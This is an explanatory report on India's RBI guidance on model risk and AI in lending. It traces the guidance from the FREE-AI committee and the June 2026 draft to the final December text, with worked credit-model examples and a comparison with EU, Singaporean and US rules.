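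Parikh and Varma (2024), in *RBI's new credit risk standards are game changer for Indian economy*, thought the RBI had identified real gaps, listing unclear definitions of a model, incomplete inventories and inadequate validation. They also expected lenders' costs to rise. Having directors approve every change would probably have been the hardest requirement to meet. A lender that adjusted each of its 20 credit models four times a year would have sent its directors 80 requests a year.

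The RBI did not finalise this circular, which would have repealed a 2002 chapter on credit risk models. That chapter was still in place in June 2026, when the RBI proposed to replace it with the new guidance.

### Seven principles and 26 recommendations

The FREE-AI committee's August 2025 report was much broader, with 26 recommendations in six groups. Three groups (infrastructure, policy and capacity) were meant to encourage AI, and the other three (governance, protection and assurance) to control its risks. The ideas on lighter rules for small loans, leniency after a first failure and shared Indian models came from this report.

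The committee recommended that lenders adopt board-approved AI policies, a wider product approval process, and audits whose depth depends on the risk, according to Outlook Business' *RBI Panel Proposes 26-Point Framework to Build AI in Financial Sector*. The annexes to the committee's report include an outline for the board policy, a sample form for reporting AI incidents, and a list of AI-specific additions to the RBI's existing Master Directions. The law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan notes that the committee also wanted the RBI to issue consolidated guidance on AI in one document.

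The committee based all this on seven principles, which it called "sutras". According to Chambers' *Fintech 2026*, they start from trust and include accountability, fairness and equity, putting people first, and favouring "innovation over restraint". AI systems should also be "understandable by design", safe, resilient and sustainable. The seven principles partly overlap with the five in Swaminathan's lecture.

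| Swaminathan's principle | Closest FREE-AI principle |
|---|---|
| Human responsibility | People first; accountability |
| Fairness and explainability from the start | Fairness and equity; understandable by design |
| Data governance | None, though some recommendations deal with data |
| Institutional capacity | None, though capacity is one of the six groups of recommendations |
| Inclusion as a design objective | Fairness and equity, in part |

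Trust was one of Swaminathan's three tests, and he discussed safety mainly as cyber risk. The committee stated a preference for innovation over restraint, but Swaminathan's lecture did not. He warned against both hype and defensiveness without ranking them.

The difference could affect when a lender launches a new model. Suppose the model would bring in many first-time borrowers, but the software to monitor it for drift won't be ready for six weeks. A manager who puts innovation first might launch at once with a few hundred loans, while one who heeds Swaminathan's warning about missing safeguards might wait. The committee's principles don't settle which choice is right, because they include accountability and safety as well as innovation.

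### From "Directions" to "Guidance"

The RBI was working on wider model rules well before the April lecture. Its regulation department, which Swaminathan was not in charge of, had put principles for model risk on its agenda for the year to March 2026. The RBI's *Annual Report* (2026), published on 29 May, described "draft Directions" that would cover all models and incorporate the FREE-AI committee's recommendations. The department was close to finishing them.

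On 24 June the RBI published the text as draft "Guidance", with comments due by 24 July. In its press release, the RBI (2026) traced the draft to the 2024 circular and the FREE-AI report but did not explain the new label, which matters because Directions bind lenders and guidance generally gives them more room. The RBI also softened the wording. In the draft, titled *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), it uses "should" for almost everything it asks of lenders and cites no legal power to compel them. If the guidance conflicts with a Direction, the Direction prevails.

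Guidance has the practical advantage of covering every type of institution in a single document. The draft applied to 11 types, from commercial banks to credit bureaus, whereas the RBI now writes its Master Directions separately for each type.

It also applied to almost every tool that affects a decision, including decision rules and spreadsheets, even if the lender didn't think of them as models. The RBI gave the example of a spreadsheet that calculates an interest rate from a borrower's credit score, collateral and loan term, which counts as a model if staff use the result to price loans.

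### A bought credit model, from purchase to retirement

Suppose an NBFC wants to buy a machine-learning model that scores personal loan applicants. Under the June draft, its staff would first write down why they want the model, what they will use it for, and how its benefits compare with its risks, including unfairness to some applicants.

They would then carry out *due diligence* on the vendor, checking before the purchase that the company is credible, the method is sound and the training data suits the lender's customers. A model trained on salaried people in Mumbai may be a poor choice for a lender to farmers in Bihar. The contract would have to give the lender enough technical documentation to validate the model, let the lender and the RBI audit it, and cover what happens if the vendor closes or the lender wants to leave.

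The model would also need an entry in the lender's *inventory*, a list of all its models. The entry would name the model's owner, developer, validator and approver, state its intended use, and show which other systems feed data into it or depend on its output. Staff could not use any model missing from the list. The inventory would let a lender find every system affected by, for example, a credit bureau's faulty records.

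The lender would next assign the model a *risk tier*. Models that matter more to customers and the business, or are harder to understand, would get a higher tier. For AI, the lender would also consider how much it relies on the model's output and how much the system does on its own. A model that refuses applicants by itself would probably rank above one that only decides which files an officer reads first. The RBI did not want one factor to cancel out another, so a simple model that decides a million loans should not get a low tier just because it is simple.

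*Independent validation* comes before the launch. The lender could not rely on the vendor's certificate and would have to test the model itself, using people who neither built it nor use it. They would examine the data, assumptions and design, and compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes. In one such test, called *back-testing*, the validators might have the model score 10,000 old loans using only the information available when the borrowers applied. If the model gives 2,000 of those borrowers a default risk of about 4 per cent, about 80 of them should have defaulted. If 180 did, the model badly understates the risk of lending to people like them.

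If the lender placed the model in its highest tier, the board's risk management committee would read the validation report and decide whether to approve the launch. The committee would also oversee every model the lender bought, whatever its tier. After approval, technical staff would check that the model gives the same results in the live system as in testing.

The lender would then monitor the model's accuracy and look for drift. It would also need to control changes to the model, which is difficult when a vendor can update the software. Before any change, staff would assess its likely effects in writing, and they would keep a log of versions and approvals. Each lender would decide which changes count as material, and after a material change the model would have to be validated and approved again.

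Suppose this lender treats a change as material if it alters more than 2 per cent of decisions. It runs the vendor's old and new versions on last month's 5,000 applications, and 150 of them, or 3 per cent, get a different decision. The validators therefore have to test the new version before it goes live. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the same update would go live without a new validation.

When retiring the model, the lender would warn everyone who depended on it and keep its inventory entry and documentation for at least ten years.

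At each stage the RBI wanted what banks call three lines of defence. The people who own the model manage its risks day to day, an independent team validates it, and internal auditors check that both have done their jobs. For a small NBFC, finding three separate groups of people who understand machine learning may be harder than carrying out any one of these tasks.

### How the AI provisions match the speech's concerns

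The June draft had a separate section on AI, which dealt with all five of Swaminathan's concerns in some form. On bias, lenders would carry out a *fairness assessment* of any model that might treat some groups of customers unfairly, and recalibrate or redesign it if necessary. They could also limit the data items that a complex model uses. But the RBI did not name any groups or choose a measure of fairness, so a lender could compare only default rates, which can hide wrongful refusals.

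To address opacity, each lender would set *explainability thresholds*, setting them higher for models that drive important decisions or strongly affect customers. A chatbot that gives branch opening hours might need hardly any explanation, but a credit model would need a lot. If nobody could fully explain a model, the lender could still use it with stronger controls, such as checking its outputs against another source before acting on them.

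This is weaker than Swaminathan's April request for an explanation suited to each audience. The draft defined explainability as a model's ability to express the important factors behind its results in an understandable way, but it did not specify who has to understand them. It also did not give a refused applicant the right to be told those factors. The applicant would still depend on the RBI's separate conduct rules, which do not treat all lenders alike.

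On data, the draft dealt mostly with quality. Under it, lenders would guard against incomplete or unrepresentative data, infringement of copyright and other intellectual property rights, and drift. The RBI left most questions about purpose, access and sharing, which Swaminathan had also raised, to the separate draft on data governance published in July.

Lenders would also assess their dependence on a small number of AI suppliers and the chance that a supplier's update changes how a model behaves. This should help a bank notice that it relies on one company for several systems, but it would not show the bank that its competitors have bought the same credit model. The RBI could find that out by comparing lenders' inventories, but the draft did not require lenders to submit them.

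The cyber controls were more specific. For AI that customers use directly, lenders would defend against prompt injection, limit how much the system remembers from a conversation and look for abnormal use. They would also use red teaming or a similar test to find weaknesses.

The press focused most on human oversight because of the *kill switch*, a way to turn a model off immediately. Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reported that no AI model should run without one. Lenders would also need people who can override the model, review its decisions regularly and understand it well enough to challenge it. The RBI asked lenders to take automation bias and decision fatigue into account, but it didn't limit reviewers' workloads or set a test of whether they catch errors.

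A kill switch is only useful if the lender has something to replace the model with. If a model handles 5,000 applications a day and the lender has 20 officers who can each assess 30, staff can handle only 600 a day without it, so managers may hesitate to turn it off. The draft asked lenders to plan for model failures with manual work, a substitute or a back-up. For this lender, a simple scorecard would probably be the only workable option.

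Under the draft, lenders would also have to tell customers when they are using an AI system directly, explain the system's limits, and let them switch to a human on request. These duties clearly apply to chatbots, but they may not apply to a credit model that works in the background, because the applicant fills in an ordinary form and never interacts with the model. Applicants might therefore never learn that the lender used AI, even though it could affect them more than a chatbot would.

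The draft also said, of all models, that lenders should handle complaints about those that customers deal with and should not use any that harm consumers. Read literally, the second rule would forbid every credit model, since even a good one refuses some people who would have repaid. Lenders will presumably read it as a ban on avoidable or unjustified harm, but the draft did not define harm.

The draft did not include the FREE-AI committee's incident form. Lenders would review failures and near misses internally, with no new duty to report them to the RBI. The committee's offer of leniency for lenders that report failures depends on a system for reporting to the RBI.

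### What changed between June and December

The RBI accepted many of the requests for more freedom. Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility* gives the fullest account of the final guidance, and Business Standard adds detail on AI and on models from outside suppliers.

| Subject | June draft | Final guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | A board-approved framework with set contents | A board-approved policy that each lender adapts to its size and risks |
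| Definition of a model | Includes decision rules and spreadsheets that materially affect decisions | Excludes fixed rule-based tools with no statistical, economic, financial or analytical basis |
| Inventory | Active, inactive and retired models, including those in development | Active and retired models |
| Records of retired models | At least ten years | A period the lender chooses |
| Opaque models from suppliers | Independent validation, with documentation guaranteed by contract | Other ways of testing; lenders can adjust due diligence and contract terms |
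| Validation before launch | Required | Can come later in exceptional circumstances, with controls and approval |
| Generative and autonomous AI | Controls on invented content, hostile inputs and automatic updates | Added safeguards for AI that generates content, uses tools or takes actions |
| Deadline | None | None |

The narrower definition of a model may have the widest effect. A rule to refuse anyone with two missed payments no longer counts as a model if a manager simply wrote it, but a scorecard still does if someone used statistics to set the points. The new wording closely resembles the definition in the US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The distinction is sensible because a two-line rule doesn't need the same validation as a neural network.

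Many of the systems that Indian lenders called AI in early 2025 were rule-based and may now fall outside the guidance. A bad rule can also exclude people, for example by refusing every applicant from a particular district. The RBI still requires lenders to have "appropriate risk management and governance processes" for rule-based tools that are material to their business.

The ten-year rule would have been a burden for minor models, but its removal could hurt borrowers with long loans. A bank might use a model to set the interest rate on a 20-year home loan, retire the model two years later and delete its records three years after that. A borrower who discovers in year eight that the model overcharged women would then find it hard to prove. The RBI does expect lenders to consider the model's risk tier, the law, audit needs and continuing dependencies when they decide how long to keep records.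 A loan with 15 years left to run looks like a continuing dependency, so a careful bank would take it into account before deleting the records.

The RBI now accepts tests of outputs alone when a lender can't inspect a supplier's model. The lender can compare the outputs with benchmarks set in advance, back-test them and check that they are stable. To test stability, it might submit the same application twice, or raise the applicant's income by ₹100 and see whether the score jumps. It can also change only the applicant's district to see whether the model uses it as a proxy for another trait.

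Output tests work less well if the vendor adds its own data. If the vendor looks up each applicant's phone or shopping records, the lender can't vary those records and may not know what they are. Output tests also can't show whether the vendor had permission to use the data it trained the model on. The lender remains accountable for the results in these cases. The guidance still tells it to identify and reduce the risks, and the June draft suggested limiting the model's use.

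Launching before validation makes sense for some models. If criminals find a new way to empty accounts, spending two months testing a fraud detector may do more harm than immediately using one that is roughly right. It is much harder to think of an emergency that requires an untested credit model. A lender that decided 2,000 applications a day would make 120,000 decisions in those two months, and any wrongly refused applicants would have gone elsewhere or given up before the validators reported.

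The RBI's final guidance is stricter than its June draft in one area. It has extra requirements for AI that generates content, accesses other systems and data by itself, or starts and carries out actions. According to Business Standard, these include human oversight, checks on outputs, and measures to deal with poor explainability and answers that vary. The draft covered generative AI and automated decisions but did not single out AI agents in this way. The change came as companies were starting to give such agents access to customers' accounts.

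Foreign banks can follow their parent group's policies if these are at least as strict as the RBI's, though their managers in India remain accountable. Some respondents wanted more detail, such as standard risk tiers, templates, and uniform rules for kill switches, validation and human oversight. The RBI declined, saying it was setting broad expectations.

### Who approves a high-risk model?

Press reports disagree on which committee will oversee daily implementation, including the approval of high-risk models. Business Standard reports that a senior management committee will do so. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) gives that job to the risk management committee of the board, as in the June draft.

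Business Standard's version seems more likely to be right. EconoTimes follows the June wording closely and still refers to a board-approved framework, which Mint says the RBI replaced with a policy. But the reports alone can't settle the question, so a lender should follow the text of the guidance.

The choice of committee affects how independent the decision is. A management committee may include the head of lending, whose bonus could depend on launching the model. Board committees usually have members from outside management, who have less to gain from a quick approval. But they meet only a few times a year and may know little about machine learning. If a board committee had 40 high-risk models to consider over four meetings, spending 15 minutes on each would take two and a half hours per meeting for models alone, so it might rely on management's assurances and approve them all.

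Even if managers now approve high-risk models, the board still approves the policy and any material changes to it. Directors could use the policy to keep some control, for instance by requiring board approval for any model that can refuse a customer without human review.

### What industry and lawyers said

Most published reaction is to the June draft and comes from people who advise lenders or sell to them. Consumer groups seem to have said little in public, though the draft affected what customers could expect when they used a chatbot or had an application refused.

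Consultants mostly welcomed the draft. Ajay Sirikonda of EY India said banks had held back on AI partly because they did not know what the RBI would permit, according to Business Standard's *RBI's AI risk framework to strengthen governance, oversight of AI models*. He thought the extra requirements would fall mainly on high-stakes uses such as credit and pricing, and that the added clarity would speed up most others. He expected implementation to be the harder part. His view is plausible and fits the RBI's finding that lenders worried about legal uncertainty, but EY earns money by helping banks comply.

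Vinod Kothari Consultants' *RBI’s Draft Model Risk Management Guidelines, 2026* warned NBFCs early on that the definition was broad enough to include even spreadsheets. According to Express Computer's *RBI's draft guidelines push banks toward AI kill switches and board oversight* (2026), a large bank may have thousands of models, so listing and grading them could take considerable work. The same article expected purchases from vendors to take longer and cost more, but said the rules might also strengthen banks' position in negotiations. A bank can tell a secretive vendor that the RBI expects banks to see the documents. The final guidance weakens that argument, because the vendor can now reply that the RBI accepts other tests.

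The consultancy Uniqus argued in *Model built or bought, the risk is still yours* (2026) that lenders need better governance of their models as well as better models. The newsletter All About Fintech observed that the draft defined the outcomes the RBI wanted. In December the RBI gave lenders more freedom over how to achieve them.

### Freedom over method, and over timing

The RBI had good reasons to give lenders discretion. Its guidance applies to both State Bank of India and single-branch co-operative banks, and requiring the same documents and committees of every bank would cost the small ones far more per loan. Small lenders also have little power over large suppliers. If the RBI had insisted on full documentation, suppliers could have refused to sell to small lenders, which might then have gone back to methods that shut out more borrowers.

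The drawback is that each lender makes most of the important choices about its own supervision. It grades its models, sets its explainability thresholds, defines a material change and decides when to start. The NBFC in the earlier example could put its credit model in a middle tier because an officer signs each refusal, and treat an update as minor unless it alters 10 per cent of decisions. It would then check very little, despite having a policy for every stage.

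RBI examiners can object to choices like these. Once a board has adopted a policy, examiners can also hold the lender to its wording, which may be easier than arguing about a broad principle. Binding rules still apply, such as the ban on small finance banks discriminating by caste, sex or religion. But an examiner will struggle with a lender that has no policy and says it is still deciding when to adopt one, because the RBI has stated that "no implementation timeline is prescribed".

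Letting lenders choose their methods is easier to defend than letting them choose their timing. The RBI proposed deadlines of three and six months in its 2024 draft, and it could give small lenders longer if they need it. It could, for example, have asked every lender to complete an inventory of its models by the end of 2027 and left the methods of validation open. An inventory would take little work for a lender with five models, and it would show examiners where to look first. The gaps in the early-2025 survey give some reason to doubt that lenders will move quickly by themselves.

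The RBI may still issue binding rules on AI, but it has not committed to a separate set of them. The day before Swaminathan's lecture, it released *Utkarsh 2029* (2026), its strategy for April 2026 to March 2029. According to Outlook Money, the strategy includes action on regulatory frameworks for AI and quantum computing in finance. A committee of the RBI's central board monitors progress on the strategy. In its June draft, the RBI referred to the strategy and said further requirements for AI models, "if any", might come later. EconoTimes reports that the final guidance also leaves open the possibility of further requirements, without a timetable.

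## Do other regulators demand more than India's?

Under the RBI's final guidance, lenders should check their models more thoroughly than American regulators now expect. The guidance covers much the same topics as Singapore's new guidelines. From December 2027, the European Union will demand more, with legal duties and large fines. Refused applicants also need a reason and a way to challenge the decision, which guidance on model risk does not provide. On these points, European and American law gives borrowers more than Indian rules do.

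The same example can be used to compare what each regulator requires. A nurse applies to a bank for a personal loan. The bank scores the application with a machine-learning model bought from a software company, and refuses the loan because the model predicts a high risk of default.

### The European Union: strict duties, postponed

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts heavy duties on uses of AI that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that denies someone a loan as an example. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and moved the start to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical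 standards were late and that countries were behind in setting up the authorities to enforce the Act. The new date applies even if the standards are not ready.

If the nurse applied after that date, both companies would have duties under the Act as passed in 2024. The software company must manage the model's risks, check its training data, document how it works and assess it against the Act's requirements before selling it. The bank must assign competent people to oversee the model, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Before first using it, the bank must also assess which groups the model could harm and what to do if that happens.

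The bank would have to tell the nurse that it uses the model. If the refusal significantly affected the nurse, the nurse could also ask for a clear explanation of the model's role and the main elements of the decision. The AI Act does not entitle the nurse to a second decision, but the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive lets applicants ask for a person to review an automated credit assessment. Member states were due to apply the directive from 20 November 2026. A bank that neglected its main duties under the AI Act could be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

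These rules have a large gap. The Legal 500 notes that a system on the market before December 2027 falls under the high-risk duties only if someone significantly changes its design afterwards. A bank could therefore buy a credit model in November 2027 and use it for years without most of these duties applying. The exemption also gives the software company a reason not to redesign an ageing model.

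The amendment also made it easier to test for bias between ethnic groups. Such tests need data on ethnicity, and European law tightly restricts its use. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), companies that build or use any AI system may now process sensitive data to find and correct bias, if strictly necessary. Previously, only the makers of high-risk systems could. Indian lenders have the same difficulty with data on caste and religion, and the RBI's guidance calls for fairness assessments but doesn't cover how to get the data.

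### Singapore: similar expectations, with dates

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026, eight weeks before the RBI's. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, as The Business Times reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

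Before buying the model, the nurse's bank should consider how transparent and explainable it is, and what to do if it behaves unexpectedly. The bank should then list it in an inventory with its approved uses, its training data and the people accountable for it. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* adds that credit decisions need stricter controls than minor uses such as proofreading emails, for which a basic policy is enough. If the bank can't reduce the risks of a supplier's AI to a level it accepts, MAS expects it to consider limiting, suspending or replacing the system.

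Most of this resembles the RBI's guidance. The clearest difference is that MAS sets deadlines. It wants inventories and risk assessments in place by October 2027, and testing, monitoring, human control and the necessary staff by October 2028. The RBI has set no such deadlines, so its examiners cannot say that a bank without an inventory is late.

Singapore's approach to fairness may also be more precise. MAS's November 2025 draft asked institutions to define a fair outcome, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. A bank might choose, for example, equal approval rates for good applicants or equal default rates. Either choice is open to criticism, but an examiner can test the model against whichever definition the bank has written down.

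The nurse gains little directly from the guidelines. Neither newspaper's account mentions a right to be given reasons for a decision or to have it reviewed. Under MAS's general policy, an institution that departs from a guideline does not commit an offence or face a civil penalty for that alone, though MAS may take the departure into account when it assesses how risky the institution is. The nurse therefore depends on MAS to notice a faulty model and put pressure on the bank.

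### The United States: weak guidance and a strong right to reasons

On 17 April 2026, six days after Swaminathan's lecture, the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk. The new guidance recommends that banks validate models, including those they buy, normally before first use. Like the RBI's final guidance, it allows validation after first use in urgent cases.

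Otherwise, the American text is much weaker. The regulators aimed it mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they state that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. They define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences and, unlike the RBI, do not address fairness to customers or a person's power to override a model.

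The American guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, for which the RBI added safeguards in December. American Banker criticised the regulators for leaving bankers to work out many questions about AI themselves. One of the regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models at the same time, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

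The nurse's rights come from a separate law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and from Regulation B, the binding rule that implements it. Both apply to small lenders as well as large ones. A lender must notify the nurse of the refusal in writing and either give specific reasons or explain that the nurse can ask for them. The nurse has 60 days to ask, and the lender then has 30 days to answer, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

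An American lender can't explain a refusal of credit simply by blaming its internal policies or saying that the applicant's score was too low, according to a passage of Regulation B quoted on BankersOnline, a forum for bank staff. The official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB, also requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. An American bank that used a simple imitation of its real model to write its refusal letters would risk breaking this rule whenever the two models relied on different factors. In India, a small finance bank has to state only the reasons that, in its own opinion, led to the refusal.

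The nurse can sue if the bank breaks the rule. According to the CFPB, an individual can recover actual losses plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In a class action, punitive damages can't exceed $500,000 or 1 per cent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. That limit would be $200,000 for a lender worth $20 million, enough to hurt it, but a bank worth $100 billion would face at most $500,000, too little to have much effect.

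American protection against biased models weakened this year. Under the legal doctrine of *disparate impact*, a lender can be liable for a practice that disadvantages one group without good reason, even if nobody intended it. Most bias in credit models is of this kind. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a rule published on 22 April 2026 removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July. The CFPB had already stopped looking for it and was concentrating on intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). If the bank's model wrongly refused nurses from one ethnic group because of a proxy nobody had noticed, the nurses would now struggle to win a case under this law.

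### The same refusal in India

If the nurse lived in India, the bank would choose when to start applying the RBI's guidance to the model, and the nurse's right to written reasons would depend on the type of lender.

| | Before using the model | What the applicant learns | Who can review the refusal | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, from December 2027 | Supplier tests and documents it; bank assesses possible harm and arranges oversight | That the bank uses AI and, on request, its role and the main elements of the decision | The bank, on request, under credit law | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
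| Singapore, from October 2027 | Inventory and risk assessment; testing and human control a year later | No right reported under the guidelines | The bank, if it chooses; MAS can question its controls | None for departing from the guidelines alone |
| United States, now | Validation recommended, mainly for large banks | Specific and accurate main reasons, at once or on request | A court, if the lender broke the law | Compensation and limited punitive damages |
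| India, no deadline for the guidance | Inventory, risk tier, and validation or output tests | Main reasons in writing at some lenders | The lender; the applicant can then complain to the ombudsman | None for the guidance alone; fines for breaching Directions |

India's securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India, amended its regulations in February 2025 to make firms solely responsible for the output of any AI they use, including AI they buy, and for the security of investors' data. The amendment binds stockbrokers and other market firms but doesn't cover the nurse's loan. It is much shorter than the RBI's guidance and doesn't explain how to validate a model, but a firm that causes harm can't argue that the rule was only advice.

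### What binding rules and principles have achieved

Binding rights are most useful when the supervisor does nothing. A German loan applicant who was refused because of a poor score from the credit bureau SCHUFA asked the bureau for more information about it. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to provide it, so the applicant went to court. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under EU data protection law if the lender relies on it heavily. The case took years, and few refused borrowers would persist that long, but the ruling applies throughout the EU and didn't require any supervisor's agreement.

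US regulators can withdraw guidance quickly. Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents* describes a 2022 CFPB circular confirming that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons for a refusal. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) told lenders not to pick reasons from a standard checklist if these didn't accurately reflect the decision. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists that date for the first circular. Lenders must still give specific reasons because Regulation B requires it.

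Binding rules can change too, but more slowly and with more chances to object than there were with the circulars. The CFPB proposed removing disparate impact in November 2025, and the change took effect eight months later. Fair housing groups sued on 27 May 2026, arguing among other things that the CFPB had broken the law on how agencies make rules, according to The National Law Review's *Fair Housing Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Rollback* (2026). They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and Consumer Finance Monitor expects written arguments to continue into January 2027. Borrowers lack the protection for now, but a judge may restore it.

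Europe's experience supports the case against detailed rules. The EU passed its AI law in 2024 and then found that the standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendment to the law gained time but left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The RBI went from a draft to final guidance in less than six months, and had time to add safeguards for AI agents, partly because it was asking for less.

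The burden on small lenders depends on how a regulator writes its rules as well as on whether they are binding. The EU's amendment gives somewhat larger companies the relief that small ones already had, including simpler documentation and lower maximum fines. According to Mondaq, these larger companies must have fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million. For a lender within these limits that has a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for neglecting its main duties falls from €15 million to €3 million, because the lower of the two caps on fines now applies. Singapore's guidelines aren't binding in the same way, but the law firm quoted by Conventus Law expected even the draft to require major work from financial institutions.

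The effect of principles also depends on how supervisors use them. American examiners have said they won't criticise a bank for ignoring the guidance. The RBI has made no such promise, so its guidance could have more effect than the American text if its examiners ask for inventories and validation reports. The RBI would need enough examiners who understand machine learning, and Swaminathan said in April that its supervisors had to learn too.

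There is little evidence yet on whether either approach reduces wrongful refusals. The European and Singaporean requirements haven't taken effect, and the RBI's guidance is two days old. The American duty to give reasons has existed for decades, but that alone doesn't show how many applicants used their refusal letters to correct a mistake.

A regulator can use guidance for some matters and binding rules for others. Validation methods change as models do, which is a good reason to leave them to guidance. A refused applicant's need for an accurate reason hardly changes, so the RBI could use its binding Directions to require every type of lender to give a reason that matches what the model actually used. Each lender could decide how to comply. Some wouldn't be able to explain their models well enough and would have to use simpler ones for refusals.
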